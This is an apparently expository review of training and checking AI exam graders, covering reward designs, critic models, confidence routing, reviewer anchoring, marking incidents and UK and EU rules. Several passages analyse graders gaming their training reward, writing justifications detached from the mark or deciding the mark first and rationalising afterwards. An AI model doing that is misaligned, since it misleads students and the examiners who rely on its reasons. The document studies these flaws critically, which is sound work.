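| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format only | 21.5% | 0.35 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format, then moves | 54.1% | 0.73 | 31.2% |
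| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format, then moves and claims | 54.5% | 0.29 | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled the number of best moves but made the written analysis much worse. The second model contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. Qwen3-8B also began listing the same move more than once when it was supposed to compare different moves. Rewarding the claims as well preserved the improvement in play and fixed the analysis.

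Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K with a much smaller model. It got 76.0% of answers right when trained on final answers alone and 76.3% when the claim checks were added. But adding the checks raised the share of written calculations that were correct from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the conclusion of the reasoning from 62.1% to 88.9%.

These measures are close to what the training rewarded, so some improvement was to be expected. As a more independent check, Kim and colleagues had three other language models rate the chess explanations out of 5, comparing solvers that found the best move about equally often. Explanations from Qwen3-8B averaged 3.4 when training included the claim checks and 2.6 when it rewarded outcomes alone. But the solver trained on outcomes alone had never learned the fixed format, so tidier text may explain part of the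 difference.

A program can also check only for errors its designers anticipated. On GSM8K, it tested whether each calculation gave the stated result. The face-mask solution from 2022 would pass, because 6 × 2 is 12. Its mistake was to claim that there are 2 days in a day, which is not a calculation. Students often make similar mistakes, doing correct arithmetic after misreading the question.

A program checking a grader's work could test whether a line of algebra follows from the one before, as well as checking quotations and totals. But there is no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish for deciding whether a paragraph supports an essay's argument. To reward a grader for getting that decision right, a developer needs a judgement from an examiner or another model to compare it with.

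## Training a grader on its marking steps

A developer training a grader usually has only gold marks, and the simplest approach is to reward the grader for matching them.

### Rewarding the mark

Wu and colleagues, whose EDIT project brings together King's College London, the University of Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the exam board AQA, calculate this reward for each attempt at marking a script:

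R_mark = max(0, 1 − |m − m*| / M)

Here m is the grader's mark, m* is the gold mark and M is the maximum mark. An attempt that produces no readable mark earns 0.

They train the grader on this reward with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. It works like the maths training in the previous section. The grader marks each script several times, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on A, which compares its reward with those of the other attempts in the group.

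Suppose a grader marks the student who struck out the sixes in 16/64 four times. The gold mark is 1 out of 3.

| Attempt | Mark | Reward | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits everything because the answer is right (grader A) | 3 | 0.33 | −1.51 |
| Credits only the correct answer (grader B) | 1 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Credits 6 as a common factor and withholds the answer mark (grader C) | 1 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
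| Says that striking out digits is not division, but also withholds the answer mark | 0 | 0.67 | −0.30 |

Graders B and C earn the same reward, and GRPO applies each attempt's reward to everything in it. Training therefore makes grader C's false claim about the number 6 more likely. It also makes the last attempt's correct remark about division less likely, because a different step made the total wrong. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same flaw in training models to solve problems, and proposes linking each rubric item to the reasoning step it concerns, so that each step gets its own reward.

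Rewarding outcomes can still teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to give a verdict on each step of a worked solution and then on the whole solution, but rewards only the overall verdict. It argues that if getting the overall verdict right requires identifying which steps are valid, the reward will favour attempts that check them properly.

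A grader may earn nearly full reward without checking the steps. On the 200 imaginary scripts in the section on agreement, a grader that looks only for the answer 1/4 would earn an average reward of 0.967. Learning to read the working could add at most 0.033, so training would do little to teach it unless the developer included many more scripts in which students reach 1/4 by striking out the sixes.

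### Finding the step that went wrong

Wu and colleagues designed EDIT to get more information out of the gold mark. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and had it mark each training script 20 times, writing out its reasoning. They then looked for the steps that made the unsuccessful attempts miss the gold mark. In one of their examples, on a question worth four marks, the grader rightly credits two points. Its only mistake is then rejecting two correct phrases because their wording differs from the mark scheme, so it gives 2.

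To find such a step, they use the measure described in the first section, which gives the probability pₖ of every possible mark after each step k. From this they calculate an expected mark and its distance from the gold mark:

m̂ₖ = 0 × pₖ(0) + 1 × pₖ(1) + … + M × pₖ(M)

eₖ = |m̂ₖ − m*|

A step helps if it reduces e and does harm if it increases e. The following hypothetical example for grader A uses invented probabilities.

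| Reasoning so far | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Expected mark | Distance from gold mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The answer 1/4 is correct | 0% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| The student divided by a common factor | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The claim about the common factor did the damage, so EDIT would select it for rewriting.

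Wu and colleagues also measure what each step depends on. They replace the student's answer with a placeholder and calculate how much less likely the model becomes to write the same step:

Support from the answer = log P(step | all inputs) − log P(step | all inputs except the answer)

They do the same for the mark scheme and the earlier reasoning. If the student's answer gives a step almost no support, the model could have written that step without seeing the answer.

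As a check, a stronger model sorted steps into those that judge a point in the student's answer and those that combine earlier conclusions. Median support from the answer was 0.72 for steps that judge a point and 0.08 for steps that combine conclusions, so the measure does distinguish the two. It shows how much a step's wording depends on the answer, but not whether the step is correct. For example, "The student removed the common factor 6" depends heavily on the student's answer but is false. EDIT therefore picks its candidates by their effect on the expected mark and uses the support scores only to decide which to rewrite first.

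This search for bad steps helped modestly. In biology, 33.5% of rewrites of the step that EDIT selected led to the gold mark in at least one of four tries, compared with 30.0% when a program picked a step at random from a similar position. For Chinese history questions, the figures were 22.0% and 16.6%.

### Rewriting the step

The model first receives the gold mark and writes a checklist recording whether the student covered each point in the mark scheme, with a quotation as evidence. It then uses the checklist, the gold mark and the whole attempt to rewrite the bad step itself as one to three short steps, without stating the mark or copying the checklist.

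Next, the model continues from the new step four times. If at least one continuation reaches the gold mark, Wu and colleagues add the repaired attempt to the training data. They also include attempts that were already right, so that the grader does not get worse at easy scripts. For biology, this produced 22,637 repaired attempts and 33,958 original ones, which the grader learned to imitate. It has neither the gold mark nor the checklist when it marks new scripts.

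The checklist resembles the record that AutoSCORE extracts before marking, but EDIT uses it only to prepare the training data. On the history questions, removing the checklist lowered QWK from 0.863 to 0.817, about as much as removing the signals that locate bad steps, which lowered it to 0.820. Removing the rule that rewrites must be small and local lowered it to 0.842.

### Penalising drift

After this rewriting phase, the grader goes through reinforcement learning. The reward includes a penalty for attempts in which the expected mark strays too far from the gold mark along the way:

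R = R_mark − γ × (1 / (M × T)) × Σ max(0, eₖ − β)

The sum runs over all T steps. β is how far the expected mark can deviate without penalty, and γ is the weight of the penalty. For biology, Wu and colleagues set β to 0.75 of a mark and γ to 0.3. They chose γ so that an attempt with the right total always earns more than one with a wrong total.

Suppose grader C's expected mark is 1.9 after it credits the "common factor", 1.4 after it refuses the mark for division, and 1.0 after it withholds the answer mark. Only the first is more than 0.75 away from the gold mark of 1, exceeding that limit by 0.15. The penalty is 0.3 × 0.15 / 9 = 0.005, so grader C earns 0.995. Grader B earns 1 if its expected mark stays within 0.75 of the gold mark. The difference is small, but GRPO compares rewards within a group, so if every attempt in a group reaches the right total, the penalty alone determines which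 attempts training favours.

A grader might also reduce the penalty by changing its own probabilities without marking any better. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues take the probabilities from a frozen copy of the grader, saved after the rewriting phase.

But the penalty depends on distance from the gold mark, not on whether a step is true. Grader C's last step wrongly withholds the answer mark, yet it brings the expected mark back to exactly 1. A grader could also keep its penalty low by signalling the right mark in its opening line and finding reasons afterwards, because its expected mark would then hardly move. Wu and colleagues want the grader to become more certain as it reasons, but a grader that decided before it started would score equally well.

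### Results on unseen questions

Wu and colleagues tested the graders on Chinese exam questions from SAS-Bench, a public collection, and on GCSE science answers that trained examiners had marked. None of the questions in the table appeared in training. QWK is calculated for each question and then averaged, with every question counting equally.

| Training | Chinese history, geography and physics (37 questions) | GCSE biology (2 questions) | GCSE physics (3 questions) |
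|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.524 | 0.456 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.794 | 0.535 | 0.465 |
| EDIT, rewriting phase | 0.831 | 0.548 | 0.472 |
| EDIT, both phases | 0.856 | 0.575 | 0.487 |

EDIT has the best figure in every column of the table, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Each Chinese question had only five test answers, which makes its QWK very unstable. The biology figures come from 2,087 answers to just two questions, so they provide little evidence of how the grader would do on other questions.

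Whether outcome training appears to help also depends on how the results are averaged. Of the 37 Chinese questions, 26 were on history, where outcome training raised QWK from 0.783 to 0.873. In Chinese physics it lowered QWK from 0.693 to 0.518. When each subject counts equally, outcome training lowered overall QWK from 0.727 to 0.689, while EDIT raised it to 0.794. When each question counts equally, outcome training's gain of 0.034 could easily be chance (p = 0.39), but EDIT's gain of 0.096 is unlikely to be (p = 0.0006).

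InT, a rival method in which the model looks for its own mistake and inserts a correction, made the grader worse at recognising physics answers that deserved no marks. There were 11 of these among the 25 Chinese physics answers. The grader gave 0 to six of them before training, seven after EDIT's rewriting phase, and none after InT's first stage of training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the inserted corrections pushed the model to look for places to give marks, so it never learned when to withhold them.

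The penalty for drift helped only after the rewriting phase. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the untrained grader, QWK on unseen biology questions was 0.518, compared with 0.535 for the outcome reward alone. After the rewriting phase, they ran reinforcement learning three times with the penalty and three times without it, and the penalty raised QWK by 0.021 on average.

Even with the full method, the grader was far from reliable on the biology questions, giving exactly the examiner's mark to 48.9% of answers. This is probably partly because the model is small. A much larger model might mark better without this training, but the study did not include one for comparison.

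### Changing the mark scheme

A grader that follows the mark scheme should change its marks when the scheme changes. Wu and colleagues tested this on the biology questions by editing the schemes in ways that made the new gold mark easy to calculate. For schemes that describe levels of quality, each worth a certain number of marks, they added 2 marks to every level, doubled every level's marks, or raised the levels by uneven amounts. For schemes that award a fixed mark for each creditable point, they multiplied the value of every point by 0.5, 1.5 or 2.

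The grader then marked the same answers again with the edited scheme. The table shows how much its marks changed as a share of how much they should have changed, so 1 is ideal.

| Edit to the mark scheme | No training | Outcome reward only | EDIT, rewriting phase | EDIT, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels: 2 marks added to each | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Levels: marks doubled | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
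| Levels: uneven increases | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Points: value halved | 1.47 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Points: value × 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Points: value doubled | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.285 | 0.297 |

Outcome training improved the marks somewhat, raising QWK from 0.701 to 0.727 on biology questions that appeared in training, but it barely changed the average distance from 1, so the grader followed edits to the scheme hardly any better than before. EDIT's rewriting phase reduced the distance by almost a third, although its QWK on unseen biology questions was only 0.013 higher than outcome training's. The reinforcement learning that followed improved the marks again but made the grader slightly less responsive to the scheme.

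InT showed the opposite combination after its first stage. QWK on the unseen biology questions was 0.494, lower than without training, but the average distance from 1 was 0.312, much better than after outcome training. The 0.312 makes InT look better than it is, because the test leaves out answers that receive 0 under the edited scheme, and InT gave more zeros than the other methods. Even so, a developer who measured only QWK would learn very little about whether a grader follows the scheme.

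All the graders did badly when the value of each point went up. If every point is worth twice as much, every mark should double, but the best grader's marks moved less than a third as far as they should have. Wu and colleagues think the models keep using the original number of points. A grader that finds three creditable points may report 3, whatever each point is worth.

Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software, as Schaus and Ronval did, easily avoids this failure. Doubling the points would then exactly double the total even if every decision was wrong, so rescaling reveals little about whether a grader has read the student's answer properly.

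Editing a single criterion would reveal more than doubling everything, because only the single-criterion edit distinguishes grader B from grader C on the 16/64 script.

| Edit to the mark scheme | Gold mark | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every criterion worth 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the answer worth 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the common factor worth 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An exam board could run this test on any grader that accepts a written mark scheme, without access to the model's internals. The board would need new gold marks only where examiners had not recorded their decisions on each criterion.

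### Gold marks as the only check

EDIT needs no human labels for individual steps, so an exam board could afford to use it on old scripts. But the training does not directly check whether a step is true. If grader C's attempt at the 16/64 script came up during training, it would be added unrepaired to the examples the grader imitates, because its total is right. A repaired attempt can also contain offsetting mistakes, since it only has to reach the gold mark.

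Errors in the gold marks cause a further problem. If an examiner gave 2 to an answer that deserved 3, the rewriting phase may replace a step that led the model to 3 with one that leads to 2. The model then learns a plausible reason for withholding a mark the student had earned.

The filter also limits what the grader can learn. The unsuccessful attempts produced no usable repair in 62.8% of cases in biology and 76.4% in Chinese history. These cases probably include attempts to grade many of the hardest scripts, where changing a single step is not enough.

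Wu and colleagues tested EDIT mainly on short answers and fill-in-the-blank questions, not on essays, and they expect it to work less well with vague mark schemes. The checklist needs points that a student has either covered or not, which a university scheme with the criterion "command of the material" does not provide.

The test with edited mark schemes is good evidence that EDIT made the grader more responsive to the rules. Examiners could check whether the grader's reasoning is also sounder by reading a sample of its attempts that reached the right mark and counting the wrong steps, as Uesato and colleagues did for maths solutions.

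### Thought trees and critics

An earlier method, "thought trees", tried to recover an examiner's separate decisions from the total mark. A team that overlapped with EDIT's introduced it in 2024 for marking science answers. For each key element in the mark scheme, a language model decides whether the student's answer contains it, and the tree branches into yes and no. Each path through the tree is a complete set of decisions, which the mark scheme converts into a mark. The path counts as preferred if that mark matches the gold mark and as rejected if it doesn't.

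The model then turns the paths into written reasons. The developers train a grader on pairs of these reasons to make the preferred one in each pair more likely than the rejected one. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO).

The 16/64 question involves three yes-or-no decisions, so there are eight possible paths. Three of these add up to 1 mark, but only one of the three credits the right criterion. Grader C's path, which credits only the common factor, would count as preferred if the model generated it.

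Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used the same trees to train a critic. They take a preferred and a rejected path for the same answer and subtract one from the other, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For graders B and A, this gives:

(0, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (−1, −1, 0)

The result shows that grader A wrongly credited the common factor and the division. GPT-4 turns each such difference into a written criticism, and thousands of these criticisms serve as training examples. If the preferred path were grader C's, the difference would be (0, −1, −1), and the criticism would be that grader A should remove the answer mark, which the student deserved.

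Li and colleagues trained two models on this material. The Reasoner marks the answer and gives reasons, and the Critic either points out a mistake or ends the discussion. In one exchange about how cells make proteins, the Reasoner gives 3 marks. The Critic objects that the student never mentioned some of the credited points, including that the amino acids bond together. The Reasoner lowers the mark to 2 but still credits the bonding, because the student wrote that ribosomes attach the amino acids. The Reasoner was right to reject that part of the objection, and the Critic accepts its reply.

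The table gives averages over six sets of short answers from school science. Every grader except the one in the first row uses the same small Llama model.

| Grader | QWK | Exactly the gold mark |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that outputs only a mark | 0.843 | 75.2% |
| Trained to imitate written reasons | 0.788 | 69.7% |
| The same grader after DPO with thought trees | 0.790 | 69.0% |
| Reasoner alone | 0.784 | 69.3% |
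| Reasoner with GPT-4 as critic | 0.628 | 61.4% |
| Reasoner with trained Critic | 0.811 | 72.5% |

Preference training made almost no difference to agreement with the human marks, while the trained Critic improved it a little. The classifier still agreed best, so a developer who cared only about agreement would choose the one grader here that gives no reasons. Ought warned of this pressure in general terms.

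GPT-4 did badly as a critic, often giving vague objections that led the Reasoner to change correct marks. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model might do much better. Training one model as both Reasoner and critic also failed, because it did not stop at the right point and its revisions made the marks worse.

People who read a sample of the exchanges found that the trained Critic had identified the error correctly in 64% of cases. In 34%, its criticism was wrong and misled the Reasoner. The Reasoner followed the Critic 97% of the time, much as the physics graders deferred to false reference solutions. A critic makes the marking easier to follow, since a teacher can read the objection and the response, but a second model that accepts nearly every objection provides little independent check on whether the objections are right.

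### Rewarding feedback on essays

Essays rarely break down into a few yes-or-no points, but feedback on them can. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on the ASAP essays to write feedback and then a mark. They work for Alibaba Cloud. One version of the grader learned only from the mark, and another also earned a reward for the feedback:

R = −|m − m*| / (0.1 × range of marks) + share of feedback items met

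A mark that is wrong by a tenth of the range therefore costs as much as failing every feedback item.

A language model judges the feedback against a list of yes-or-no items, about 21 for each essay question. The items cover whether the feedback deals with everything it should, cites evidence, describes the essay accurately and is safe. Training would have taken an estimated 959 hours using the judge at every step, so Jin and colleagues checked the feedback every 30 steps and kept rewarding it only while its quality was below a threshold. This reduced the judge's use to 290 of 6,075 steps and the training time to 156 hours.

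| Grader | QWK | Share of feedback items met |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | 0.618 |
| Trained on marks only | 0.802 | 0.446 |
| Trained on marks and feedback | 0.803 | 0.679 |

The two trained graders agree with human marks almost equally well, but training on marks alone made the feedback much worse. People who compared the feedback without using the list of items also preferred the untrained model's feedback to that of the grader trained on marks alone in 89% of pairs. They preferred the feedback of the grader trained on both to that of the marks-only grader in 96%.

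On one essay question, Jin and colleagues tracked the grader trained only on marks throughout its training. Its QWK rose from 0.05 to above 0.83. The share of feedback items met rose from 0.640 to 0.702, then fell to 0.433. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model initially used the feedback to work out the mark, then learned to predict the mark directly from the essay, so the feedback no longer affected its reward.

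If they are right, the grader still wrote its reasons before the mark, but those reasons no longer affected the mark. Jin and colleagues could test this by replacing the feedback with feedback on a different essay just before the grader gives its mark. If the mark stays the same, the grader did not use the feedback. The same test on the grader trained on both would show whether better feedback has more influence on the mark.

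The gains in feedback were also uneven. The share of feedback with a practical suggestion for revision rose from 2% to 100%, and the share that correctly identified the student's position rose from 14% to 97%. But the share with accurate quotations rose only from 37% to 42%, and the share with correct advice on language errors from 42% to 48%. A model can meet the requirement for a practical suggestion by adding a sentence of advice to every reply, but to quote accurately it must copy the essay faithfully. A program could check quotations with less computation than a judge model needs, and reward them separately.

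Jin and colleagues give every item the same weight, so feedback with an accurate quotation and no advice can score the same as feedback with advice and a false quotation. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to adding up points this way and instead use a statistical model from educational testing. It treats the pattern of items met as evidence of overall quality and accounts for how well each item separates good responses from bad ones. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on medical and science tasks. It might help with feedback, but it assumes that all items reflect a single underlying quality, and giving good advice may have little to do with quoting accurately.

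The evidence that the feedback improved is fairly strong, because the human comparisons used different criteria from the training reward. But the two people who compared the feedback were algorithm engineers, not teachers, and nobody tested whether students wrote better essays after reading it. Jin and colleagues also did not measure how often the model that judged feedback during training agreed with the one that judged it afterwards.

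Nothing in the reward requires the feedback to explain the mark. The items on accuracy compare the feedback with the essay, and the mark is rewarded separately. In one example, human markers gave 3 out of 3 to a student's essay on why a story ends with a girl deciding to retake her driving test. The grader trained on both marks and feedback met 15 of the 21 items, but criticised the essay for staying "largely on the surface of the plot". The grader trained only on marks met 10 items and called the essay "nuanced and emotionally resonant". Its feedback praised analysis that wasn't there and offered no advice, but a student could have guessed from it that the essay had earned a high mark.

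## What human review and appeals can catch

The usual safeguard for AI marking is a person who checks each mark before it counts. This works only if that person notices when a mark is wrong.

### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer usually has the student's answer, the mark and the justification. Suppose a teacher reviews the full marks that grader A gave the student who struck out the sixes in 16/64. Grader A commented that the student had correctly simplified the fraction, and a teacher who glances at the answer, 1/4, will probably agree. The teacher would be more likely to notice a problem if grader A had instead credited "the common factor 6".

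| | Poor justification | Persuasive justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mark | Easy to catch | Hard to catch without marking the script afresh |
| Right mark | The reviewer may change a correct mark | Nothing looks wrong, even if the grader used a shortcut |

Better-written justifications can make review less effective if the marks don't improve too. Accurate quotations help because the teacher can check them quickly, but fluent praise for a mistaken answer makes the mistake harder to see.

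A reviewer is most likely to catch a persuasive error by marking the script before reading what the model wrote, but that takes as long as ordinary marking. Wonkhe quotes Ofqual's working paper on AI marking as finding "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response.

### Does seeing the AI's mark sway the reviewer?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number they have already seen. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how 1,339 teachers in Greece responded to a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The fair mark was 8 in half the scenarios and 2 in the others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either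 a colleague or an AI, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average remaining error, "colleague" | Average remaining error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too generous) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points (22%) when the mark was too harsh. It made no clear difference when the mark was too generous.

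Wonkhe concludes that teachers defer to AI in the direction that hurts students. That is a fair reading of the label's effect, but the errors left after review were larger for generous marks, whether teachers thought AI or a person had given them. Reviewers like these would also let many undeservedly high marks through.

The suggested mark was wrong by 3 points, and the teachers' final marks were still wrong by about half to two-thirds of that on average. Some of this may be anchoring, but Goulas and colleagues had no comparison group that marked without seeing a suggestion. The teachers may also have been careless, since each marked one invented exercise in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. Carelessness would not explain the effect of the label, because the study assigned the labels at random.

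Choosing reviewers who are comfortable with technology may not help. The label had a clear effect on teachers who rated their technological literacy highly and no detectable effect on the others. However, the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

Two registered trials could fill some of the gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, teachers grade short examples with no AI grade, a suggested grade alone, or a suggested grade plus some context and a one-sentence rationale. This could show how far a suggestion moves the mark and whether a reason makes it more persuasive. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, teachers mark real handwritten work with or without an AI assistant, and the researchers vary the student's name to look for bias.

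It would also help here if the reviewer marked the script before seeing the AI's mark. Ofqual's working paper, as Wonkhe quotes it, says marking in parallel "avoids anchoring".

### Passing on the uncertain scripts

Routing scripts by the model's confidence reduces the amount of human marking. The marks with the highest confidence stand, and the other scripts go to a person.

Suppose a language model marks 1,000 scripts and gets 100 wrong. It flags the 200 scripts where its confidence is lowest, and 70 of those have wrong marks. If examiners correct all 70, 30 wrong marks remain among the 800 scripts that nobody reads. Reviewing a fifth of the scripts has reduced the error rate from 10% to 3%. A random sample of 200 would have contained only about 20 of the errors.

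This assumes that the examiners correct every wrong mark they review. If they correct only half of the 70, then 35 wrong marks get through review and the total is 65.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, tested routing on 4,562 science answers from SciEntsBank. They had the small model GPT-OSS-20B mark each answer right or wrong. They measured its confidence by prompting it for a self-rating, calculating the probability it gave to its verdict, and repeating the marking to see how often the verdict stayed the same.

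None of these worked well enough alone, so the researchers trained a separate program to combine them. It also used the length of the answer and a measure of how much human markers' verdicts varied on similarly worded answers:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of similar answers that people marked correct. H is 0 if all those answers got the same verdict and 1 if the verdicts were evenly split. The program learned from human marks on a tenth of the answers, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

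The table shows how far stated confidence was from actual accuracy. The researchers grouped answers by confidence level, and the last column gives the gap for the worst group.

| Source of confidence | Average gap (percentage points) | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| Probability of the verdict | 9.6 | 22.1 |
| Repeated marking | 2.9 | 27.9 |
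| Combined, without similar answers | 6.6 | 15.5 |
| Combined, with similar answers | 4.4 | 10.0 |

Repeated marking looks best on average but has the largest gap, so an exam board that relied on it could be badly wrong about one group of scripts.

The model's verdicts were right 70.4% of the time overall. When the combined method set aside the least certain 40%, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. For every 1,000 answers, people would have to mark 400, and about 60 wrong marks would remain among the 600 that nobody read.

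These figures also imply that about 236 of the 400 answers passed on, or 59%, had wrong verdicts. Since there were only two possible verdicts, reversing all 400 would have been more accurate than keeping them. The program had learned from the human marks where the model tended to go wrong, so it was partly grading the answers itself. An exam board would probably need human marks on similar answers to get the same benefit. Cong and colleagues tested only one model on one collection, and a stronger model would probably leave fewer errors.

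### Sure for the wrong reasons

A grader can be confident because it has checked the working or because a shortcut gives a clear result. A program that only counted words would give the same mark every time, so repeated marking would show it as perfectly confident. Grader A would probably be confident in its 3 out of 3 for the struck-out sixes, because the final answer of 1/4 is clearly correct.

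Comparing similar answers might not help either. If nearly all the students who wrote 1/4 had earned full marks, this script would look safe. Routing is therefore likely to miss some errors on unusual scripts where a normally reliable shortcut fails.

Examiners can look for such errors by marking a random sample of the scripts that the grader did not flag, without seeing its marks. If 30 of 800 scripts have wrong marks, a sample of 50 has about a 14% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 100 has about a 2% chance.

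### How errors came to light in live use

In 2025, an AI scoring system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays from Massachusetts's state tests, NBC10 Boston reported. A teacher in Lowell read her third-grade pupils' essays, noticed that some of the scores did not make sense, and reported the problem. People were already rereading a tenth of the essays as a check. A random tenth would contain about 140 of the wrong scores, but a reader who finds one sees only a single disagreement and may take it for an ordinary difference of opinion.

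In an older case, reported by The Verge in 2020, a boy received a poor mark on a short answer within a second of submitting it to Edgenuity, an online learning platform. His mother realised that no person could have read it so quickly. She and her son found that adding a string of relevant keywords to his answers earned him full marks.

In both cases, someone outside the scoring process noticed the problem by comparing an answer with its score. Students, parents and teachers can do this only if they get the marked work back.

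### What the rules require

England's rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual (2024) explains in its policy on AI that using AI as the sole marker fails this requirement, and adds that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make such marks unfair. Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reports Ofqual's statement that the regulatory approach "remains the same". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person". Using a model as the sole marker would therefore break the rules even if every mark were correct.

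Ofqual also requires assessors to apply the criteria accurately and consistently, and marking has to take account of all admissible evidence. Williamson points out that this would be hard to show for a black-box grader, which might have looked at only the first half of an answer. *Principles of AI use in marking* is a working paper that imposes no duties of its own and does not specify how much human involvement is enough. Awarding bodies have to turn the policy into instructions for assessors, and NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* tells assessors to review AI output critically.

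The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk. Developers must make these systems appropriately accurate and design them so that people can oversee and override them. The Act mentions the danger of relying on a system's output automatically, but it does not require a person to decide every mark. If a decision based on the system seriously affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Some limited uses are exempt, such as checking afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern.

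The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so institutions need to check which date is in force.

Data-protection law applies whether or not the system counts as high-risk. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A final exam grade could well qualify, but a homework mark probably would not. One exception is explicit consent, in which case the student can still contest the decision and ask for human intervention. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions but keep these safeguards.

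An AI's mark that a person quickly signs off may still count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a university that nearly always accepts the AI's mark.

Article 15, which covers access to personal data, is a clearer basis for students' right to explanation than Article 22, which OpRaise cites. The court ruled in 2025 that people can ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" in an automated decision. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a faithful justification. A plausible explanation written after the mark might not meet it, although the case concerned credit checks, not language models that mark essays.

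| Rules | Accurate marks | Explained marks | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual | Required | Not required by the rule on AI | Required |
| EU AI Act | Appropriate accuracy | On request, if the effects are serious | Oversight, but not of every mark |
| GDPR | No specific standard for marking | On request, for significant automated decisions | Required for significant decisions, with exceptions |

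### Appeals when no examiner formed a view

When a student challenges a mark, the examiner can usually return to the script and defend the judgement. If a model gave the mark, asking it for its reasons produces a new text, which may have little to do with the original decision. Marking the script again with the same model may repeat the same error. If the company has updated the model since the exam, the university would be testing a different grader. Poudyal argues in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review) that universities should reconsider their approval whenever an update changes how students are assessed.

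The best remedy is for an examiner to re-mark the script without seeing the AI's mark. If the grader recorded a decision for each criterion, the student can also say which decision is wrong. But students have little reason to appeal marks that are too high, and a persuasive justification may discourage them from challenging ones that are too low. Appeals therefore cannot show how many errors a grader makes.

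Wonkhe set out a further difficulty for UK universities in October 2026. Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA cannot consider matters of academic judgement, so a student cannot use it to argue that an essay deserved a better mark. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and holds that a decision does not qualify simply because an academic made it.

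Wonkhe argues that the protection for academic judgement depends on an expert having read the work and formed a view. The OIA can examine who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact. If an academic only approved the model's mark, a student might argue that there was no academic judgement to protect. The savings from AI marking come largely from academics not repeating the assessment themselves, but skipping that step also puts the protection at risk.

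The argument is plausible but untested. In a case the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than the result of an AI-detection tool. A university that openly uses AI to mark could not make the same denial. If it kept records, it could still show that an academic had read the essay and reached a mark independently. If it had no such records and a complaint succeeded, the essay would more likely be marked again than given a higher mark by the OIA, which does not act as an examiner.

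### Three roles for AI

OpRaise proposes three roles for AI in university marking.

For quality assurance, a model marks alongside a human examiner, and a large difference between their marks triggers a review. An examiner still judges every piece of work, and marking first prevents the examiner from anchoring on the model's mark. This costs more than human marking alone, and because the models bunch their marks, it would cause false alarms. The combined models in the project marked firsts nearly 12 points too low on average, so a 10-point trigger would send a typical first for review even if the examiner was right. Universities could reduce these false alarms by correcting for the bunching before they compare marks.

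A model that assists an examiner might sort scripts by likely quality or uncertainty, or expand the examiner's brief comments into feedback. Sorting by uncertainty has the same weaknesses as routing by confidence. Expanding comments does not change the mark, but the model may add reasons that the examiner never had.

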